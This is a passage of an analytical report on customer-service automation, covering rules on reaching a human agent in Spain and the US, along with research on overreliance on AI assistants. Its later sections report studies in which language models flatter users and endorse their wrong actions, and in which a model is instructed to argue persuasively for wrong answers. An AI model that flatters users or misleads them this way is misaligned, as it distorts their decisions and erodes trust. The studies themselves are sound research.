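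Disclosure can greatly reduce an operator's sales. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues report a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. The chatbot sold as well as the company's proficient staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. When it told them at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%.

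The experiment does not show whether disclosure benefited customers. Suppose a hundred calls would have produced ten sales, and disclosure cuts them to two. The eight people who didn't buy may have missed a useful product, or they may have avoided a bad purchase they would have made only because they felt awkward refusing a person. To find out which, researchers would need to follow the buyers and compare cancellations, missed payments and complaints. The result is also a poor guide to calls for help, because someone who calls about a wrong bill still needs it corrected after learning that a machine has answered.

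The experiment didn't test whether disclosure makes people more careful with a machine's answers. The warning that lowered people's expectations of the chatbot Jamie also said that it might not be able to help. A caller who knows only that a machine is speaking doesn't know how often it is wrong or which of its answers need checking. In a case like Air Canada's, a warning about the fare answer, with the written policy attached, would be more useful than a general notice at the start.

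### Spain's right to a person

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), bans companies from relying solely on answering machines or similar systems. Callers must be able to ask for a person from the main menu and at any later point in the conversation. That person must reply in real time and identify themselves at the start.

Companies must answer 95% of these requests "on average" in under three minutes, and they may not cut callers off because the wait is too long. A caller who is unhappy with an agent can ask for a supervisor on the same call. If the company can't arrange that within three minutes, it may call back the same working day.

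Under the law, a call counts as answered only if the caller could explain why they rang and ask for an agent, so a recorded greeting isn't enough. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it complied.

The law covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy, passenger transport and post. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if, in the previous year, they had at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Telecoms and financial companies follow the rules of their own sectors first, and this law applies to whatever those rules don't cover. It applies to public services only when they deal with people as customers, which probably excludes tax offices. Breaches are consumer-protection offences, with penalties under existing national and regional law.

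Companies still have a few weeks to prepare. The law's preamble describes a six-month transition, but Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* and the consultancy Management Solutions both give the deadline as 28 December 2026.

The three-minute limit is ambiguous. It could mean that 95 of every 100 people who ask for an agent must get one within three minutes, or, more loosely, that the quickest 95 must wait less than three minutes on average, in which case some of them could wait much longer.

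Meeting the strict reading instead of the loose one could be expensive. The help desk in the earlier queueing example receives nine calls an hour, and each agent can handle ten. With one agent, callers wait 54 minutes on average. A second agent cuts the average to about a minute and a half, which satisfies the loose reading, but 16% of callers still wait more than three minutes. Meeting the strict reading takes a third agent, which reduces that share to about 2%. The extra cost would be proportionately smaller for large call centres, which can share work among agents more efficiently.

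A company could also meet the limit with agents who answer immediately but can't approve refunds, like the first-level staff Dukes and Zhu describe. The law makes this harder by requiring suitable training and letting callers ask for a supervisor, but a supervisor who can't approve refunds either wouldn't help the caller.

### American plans and proposals

In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees how American financial companies treat their customers, published *Chatbots in consumer finance*. According to CUCollaborate's *CFPB Says Chatbots Must Comply With Consumer Protection Laws*, the report warned that chatbots could trap customers in "continuous loops of repetitive, unhelpful jargon or legalese", and that customers who found a way to reach a person might face unreasonable waits.

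The CFPB also warned that a chatbot might not recognise when a customer was invoking a legal right. For example, someone disputing a card payment may say only "I never bought this", and a chatbot that answers with general advice about checking statements has missed the dispute. The bureau reminded banks that existing consumer law applied to their chatbots, but its report didn't create a right to speak to a person.

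In August 2024, as part of an initiative called "Time Is Money", President Biden's administration proposed that the CFPB write a rule letting customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button. The bureau changed direction under the next administration. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* describes withdrawing more than a dozen final and proposed rules and nearly 70 guidance documents, so a one-button rule from the same leadership looks unlikely.

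The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and cable companies, opened a related inquiry in October 2024. It asked whether companies offered live phone support "within a reasonable timeframe", according to *FCC to Scrutinize Customer Service Practices Across Communications Industry*. TLP's *FCC Adopts NOI Seeking Input on Customer Service Practices* (2024) reports that the FCC also asked about the role of AI. Such an inquiry gathers comments and imposes no duties.

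By March 2026 the FCC was focusing on where agents work. The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) proposes rules for phone, cable and satellite television companies, including the internet services they sell. These companies would have to tell callers when an overseas call centre was handling the call, and transfer them to an American one on request. The FCC's *Order Granting Extension of Time* (2026) gave people until 29 June to submit final comments. The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted a final rule since.

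These rules might not help a caller stuck with a machine, because the right to a transfer applies only when a foreign call centre is involved. The FCC also proposes to cap the share of calls that companies handle overseas, possibly at 30%. A company could perhaps meet that cap by replacing foreign agents with an AI voice agent, which would make it harder to reach a person.

The FCC asks whether a transfer is complete when the phone rings at the American call centre or only when someone answers, and what should happen if the call drops on the way. If ringing were enough, a company could send callers to an unattended desk and report every transfer as complete. The FCC also proposes that transferred callers should wait no longer than people whose calls go straight to the American centre. This would stop companies from making callers wait longer because they asked for a transfer, but it wouldn't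 limit how long everyone waits.

A bill in the US Senate, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, comes closer to giving callers a right to reach a person. A company that used AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of each contact and, on request, immediately transfer the customer to a human agent in the United States. Callers could ask by saying a word such as "agent", where the technology allowed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish breaches as it punishes violations of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices.

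Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the bill on 29 July 2025. The U.S. Senate record lists no action after its referral to a committee that day. If the bill became law, companies' duties to callers would apply a year after that.

Its wording leaves three large gaps. It doesn't define "immediately", so a company might argue that an instant transfer into a two-hour queue was enough. It covers only for-profit businesses, which leaves out the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service. And it gives callers the right to a transfer only if the company uses AI or overseas agents, so a company with American staff and a plain touch-tone menu might not have to offer one.

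### Measuring whether callers got help

The Postal Service's auditors wanted completed calls counted separately from abandoned ones, but neither the FCC's proposal nor the US Senate bill would require companies to report how many problems they solved. The FCC's reports would cover transfers, waiting times and dropped calls, which could reveal long waits but not wrong answers. The Senate bill would only require companies to certify each year whether they had complied.

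Spain's law goes further by requiring companies to answer every point a customer raises, give reasons if they refuse a request, and avoid generic replies. They can't close a case merely because their own deadline has passed. They must also measure their service quality and have an accredited auditor check the published figures every year.

But under this law, a complaint is "resolved" once the company has given its decision, even if the customer still has the problem. The decision can be a refusal, as long as the company gives reasons. If a complaint is incomplete, the company must give the customer at least ten working days to supply what is missing, after which it can treat the complaint as resolved. A company could exploit this by asking for one more document and waiting for some customers to give up, and an auditor who checked only the arithmetic wouldn't notice.

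How long an operator checks for repeat calls can also distort the figures. Suppose a machine completes 1,000 calls and gives a wrong answer in 100 of them. Ten of those callers ring back within a day, another 50 later that month, and nobody else calls again. An operator that checks for a day reports 99% resolution, and one that checks for a month reports 94%, although the true figure is 90%. If Chloe had called on Monday, the one-day rule would count her call as a success, because she wouldn't miss her parcel until Friday.

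An outside check of the answers would avoid this problem and would be a small expense for an operator with millions of calls. To estimate an error rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, an auditor would need a random sample of about 385 calls. At ten minutes each, checking them would take roughly 64 hours.

### The case against mandates

A guaranteed route to a person costs far more than an audit. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, about the FCC's proposal, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *FCC Call Center Comments Filed* that a right to be transferred to a person would make calls and queues longer. Crenshaw says companies would need spare staff and might raise prices to cover them, while callers might have to explain their problem twice. Crenshaw also argues that competition already pushes companies to improve their service, and that Congress never gave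 the FCC power over call centres. If the courts agreed on that last point, they would strike down the FCC's rules even if the rules worked well.

This forecast comes from an interested party, and much of it concerns moving calls between countries. Crenshaw points out that American salaries can be more than 20 times those in some other countries, but that difference doesn't affect the cost of moving a call from a machine to an agent already working in the United States.

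The argument about queues does apply to machines. At the one-agent help desk, if a new right to reach a person brought in one more call an hour, the average wait could more than double unless the operator added staff. Without a limit on waiting time, the right may therefore make callers wait longer. A limit such as Spain's makes the operator pay for the extra staff first, though it may pass the cost on to customers.

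The Senate bill drew similar objections. Mitchell (2025) reports in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* that industry analysts warned the bill could create more problems than it solved. In Smart Customer Service's *Bill Seeks to Protect Americans' Access to U.S.-Based Customer Service*, Baker Johnson of UJET, which sells call-centre software, blames poor service on outdated systems that don't share information. UJET would profit from replacing those systems, but a right to reach a person is less useful if the agent can't see what the caller has already told the automated system.

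Another executive quoted in the same article worries that the bill would discourage useful technology. The effect should depend on how good the technology is. If the wait for an agent is three minutes, a machine that succeeds 40% of the time has to take less than 1.2 minutes to save callers time on average, while one that succeeds 90% of the time can take almost 2.7. A short guaranteed wait would draw callers away from bad machines more than from good ones.

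Gatekeeper aversion would probably lead some callers to avoid even good machines. But people are more willing to try a chatbot when the wait after a failure is short, so a reliable way to reach a person could persuade some callers to try the machine first.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of a legal right to reach a person. Spain could provide a good test, because retailers and other companies just below the size limits don't have to comply. Researchers could compare waiting times, opening hours, prices and the number of unsolved problems at these companies and at those just above the limits, before and after the deadline. They would have to collect much of this data from the smaller companies, since the law doesn't require those companies to publish it. They should also place test calls to check whether companies meet the three-minute limit by hiring more agents or by making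 the option to ask for one easy to miss.

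## Whether the phone record applies to today's AI assistants

The phone record seems to support a warning that today's AI assistants will drift away from their users' interests unless someone checks them other than those who pay for them. People learn from a system's failures and then avoid it, but there is little evidence of the people it has misled. Whoever pays for the system also chooses how to measure its success.

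This argument omits a necessary premise, that the payer gains something at the user's expense. If the payer and the user want the same thing, letting the payer choose the measure does no harm. The first two premises also have conflicting implications for whether providers will fix failures. If people abandon systems that fail them, providers have a reason to fix the failures, but only the ones people notice. A provider that responded only to lost users would therefore fix dead-end menus long before plausible wrong answers.

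### Whether people learn from an assistant's mistakes

Callers who reach the wrong department find out as soon as someone answers, but people who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar subject may never learn that its answer was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. Some students saw the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did.

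The table shows how often students ended up agreeing with the model in the fifth discussion. The "unsure" rows come from two experiments with 251 students in all, in which the model argued for a wrong answer about half the time. The other rows come from a third experiment, in which the model always argued for a wrong answer.

| Student's own answer | Saw correct answers? | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
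|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Students who never saw the correct answers followed the always-wrong model about as often as the always-right one (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). So people learn from a model's failures, but only if they find out about them. Even the students who did find out learned slowly. After seeing the model get four answers in a row wrong, 61% of the unsure students still accepted its fifth.

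The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the participants were psychology students with little at stake and few companies would tell an assistant to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it could. The difference between students who saw the correct answers and those who didn't is more reliable, since the model had the same instructions for both groups.

The experiments also give little evidence that people distrust machines simply because they are machines. In a fourth experiment, participants accepted the language model's position 83% of the time and a human adviser's position 65% of the time. Having an assistant available may even discourage people from checking facts. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who used AI to answer medical questions checked facts less and did worse.

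### What misled users leave behind

The second premise holds up well. In the first of these experiments, students were much more confident in their answer to the fifth question after the discussion, but no more likely to be right. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%.

Asking users how often an assistant is wrong may be more useful than asking whether they are satisfied. Among students who never saw the correct answers, those with an unreliable model followed it as readily as those with a reliable one, but they said it had been wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 7).

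Computer use can also leave traces that a phone call doesn't. One experiment, reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a language model into which researchers had planted false information. The people who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). The study itself reports that some had doubts and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted the answer anyway. A provider could use such patterns to choose which conversations to check, but it would still have to check them, because people copy correct answers too.

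A company can check answers more easily because it can compare them with its own rules and account records. A general assistant's provider has the conversation but seldom learns what happened afterward, such as whether the user filed the wrong tax form.

### Captive callers and willing users

A company's AI service agent operates in almost the same setting as an automated phone system. A language model makes the conversation easier, but a customer with a strange charge on a phone bill still has to deal with whatever system the phone company provides, because only the company can correct the bill. The company also still saves money when the contact ends without involving a human agent.

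People choose a general assistant such as ChatGPT for themselves and can switch to another within minutes. They seem to like choosing, since Gartner found that customers used third-party AI tools more than companies' own chatbots. The provider earns money from subscriptions or advertising, so it wants users to come back and may gain if they stay longer.

The two systems could therefore fail the same customer in opposite ways. The phone company's agent might tell her the charge is correct and close the case. A general assistant might agree too quickly that the company cheated her, then keep offering to draft letters.

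Some people can leave a service more easily than others. Taxpayers can't choose another tax agency, but phone customers can usually switch companies when their contract ends. Someone whose AI assistant has months of their notes and past conversations may find it harder to switch than a new user would.

### Job applicants and an AI interviewer

Job applicants are in a weak position too, because they could lose the chance of a job by refusing to talk to the interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let another 13,396 applicants choose. The AI interviewer said at the start of the call that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

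Only 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant wouldn't talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to start a job and stay at least a month. Among the 14% of invited applicants who completed a survey, the AI was rated less natural, but willingness to recommend the firm was about the same.

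Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The procedure may have raised that share, because the AI phoned people who hadn't chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. But when a human recruiter asked applicants in person, 69% still picked the AI. Speed was probably a large part of the appeal, since the AI could start an interview straight after the invitation.

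Recruiters gave higher scores to AI interviews than to their own, so they may have been more lenient with applicants they hadn't met. Leniency wouldn't easily explain why people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely both to start the job and to be there a month later. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision adds that the people hired were no less productive.

These results fit the earlier evidence that callers are mostly trying to avoid failure and delay. An applicant who chose the AI didn't risk having to queue again for a human interviewer. The firm also had good reason to want a full conversation, and half of the AI interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. A company that saves money by ending calls early might use the same technology very differently.

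### Borrowers and an AI debt collector

People who are behind on a loan generally don't want to be called about it. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls from a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers. The lender left nearly all newly overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days, so the researchers could compare debts just below and just above the cut-off. After a month, the lender had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount on the debts left to the AI, and after a year about 5 points less.

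The lender also ran a randomised test on larger debts. The AI called half of the borrowers for the first five days before people took over, while people called the other half throughout. By the fifth day the AI group was 12 points behind. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to pay late on each of the next 12 monthly payments.

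These borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, so a count of hang-ups would not show them avoiding it. But the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people don't feel they owe a machine anything, or find it less embarrassing to let one down. That differs from both evasion and distrust, since a borrower can believe what the AI says about late fees and still not pay.

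Worse results for the lender weren't always worse for borrowers. Some may have kept money they needed for rent, while others ran up late charges and damaged their credit records. The technology was also older than today's. Upgrades to the AI between August and October 2021, during the study period, raised what it collected in the first five days by 3 points.

The language model in the student experiments was more persuasive than a person, while the automated debt collector was less persuasive than one. The difference in technology may explain part of this, but the requests also differed. Students lost nothing by changing an answer about physics, whereas borrowers had to hand over money.

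### Flattery in general assistants

The main worry about assistants that people choose to use is that they will tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did. When the researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of cases on average.

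In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering model or one that didn't flatter them. Those who used the flattering model were more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A provider that chose between the two models by ratings or return visits would therefore have picked the flattering one.

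*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against this worry. In the study, 1,500 people made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either alone or after talking to an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they talked to the AI than if they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the reverse.

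The gain seems to have come from the information the AI provided. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the AI were somewhat more accurate, and they moved furthest from their initial leaning when the AI gave more opposing arguments. They may also have discounted its flattery, as they would a salesperson's praise.

A more flattering version of the AI narrowed the differences less. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery over time.

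The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that didn't flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. People may like roughly the amount of flattery they get now. If so, providers have little reason to increase or remove it. The topic also matters, because someone deciding how to invest wants to get it right, while someone describing a quarrel may mainly want support.

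### Advertising and who chooses the measure

Advertising gives providers another reason to want people to use their assistants more. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in January 2026 that it would test ads below answers on its free and $8-a-month plans. By 21 October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and offered ChatGPT Ads in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, so longer conversations give OpenAI more chances to earn money.

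OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements won't influence answers and adds, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The system's design gives the first promise some support, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the replies and another selects the advertisements. But separate software doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if a company trained it to raise advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models that way, but outsiders can't easily confirm this.

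For now the incentive looks modest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, while the cheapest paid plan costs $96 a year. Losing one subscriber on that plan would cost OpenAI as much as losing the advertising revenue from roughly a hundred average users. Advertising could come to matter more, since the number of advertisers grew fivefold between late August and October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

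The third premise, that whoever pays chooses the measure, doesn't quite hold for these products. Subscribers pay for ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides what to measure. When it reviewed its first advertising tests, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the advertisements. Someone who leaves an advertisement on the screen may find it useful, or may not have bothered to close it. Like a containment rate, a low dismissal rate can lead a company to treat a lack of response as success.

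Unlike callers to a tax office, people who subscribe to an AI assistant can leave. This gives providers a reason to fix whatever annoys users, which may be why Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise in flattery. Providers have much less reason to fix wrong answers that users believe. The argument from phone systems therefore goes too far in predicting that every assistant will drift, but its warning about unnoticed errors applies whether or not users can leave.

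An outside auditor could test for drift by asking ChatGPT the same questions through accounts with and without advertising. If both sets of accounts used the same model, but those with advertising got longer conversations, more follow-up offers or more suggestions to buy something, the advertising incentive would be affecting the answers.

### What greater capability may change

More capable assistants will probably reduce the evasion caused by system failures, though callers who remember the old menus may keep pressing 0 for a while. Better performance won't placate customers who resent the company for using a machine at all.

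Overtrust may instead grow as assistants improve, though this is also a prediction. No published study seems to have followed the same users while their assistant improved. The nearest evidence is the "confident and correct" part of the student experiments. After seeing the model get four answers right, 67% of students gave up a correct answer of their own for its wrong one, compared with 38% of those who had talked to the same model without seeing the correct answers. A proven record seems to make the next mistake more persuasive, though it is not unreasonable to trust an adviser with a perfect record.

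Rarer errors also give people fewer chances to learn. If an assistant is wrong one time in five and the user notices every error, the user has a 67% chance of catching at least one in the first five answers. If it is wrong one time in fifty, the user needs about 35 answers for an even chance of catching one, or about 69 if they notice only half the errors.

Fewer errors are still a benefit, and people can make worse decisions by trusting AI too little. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, but participants rejected so much good advice that they could have been right in at most 64% of cases. They would have done better by always following the advice. Changing how the AI presented its advice made people follow it more or less often, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

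The danger grows if people start trusting a better assistant with bigger decisions. Suppose it is wrong 2% of the time and checking an answer takes $1 worth of effort. If a mistake would cost $30, skipping the check loses 60 cents on average, so it makes sense not to check, but if a mistake would cost $300, the average loss is $6. Someone who rightly stopped checking answers to small questions could easily keep skipping the check on large ones.
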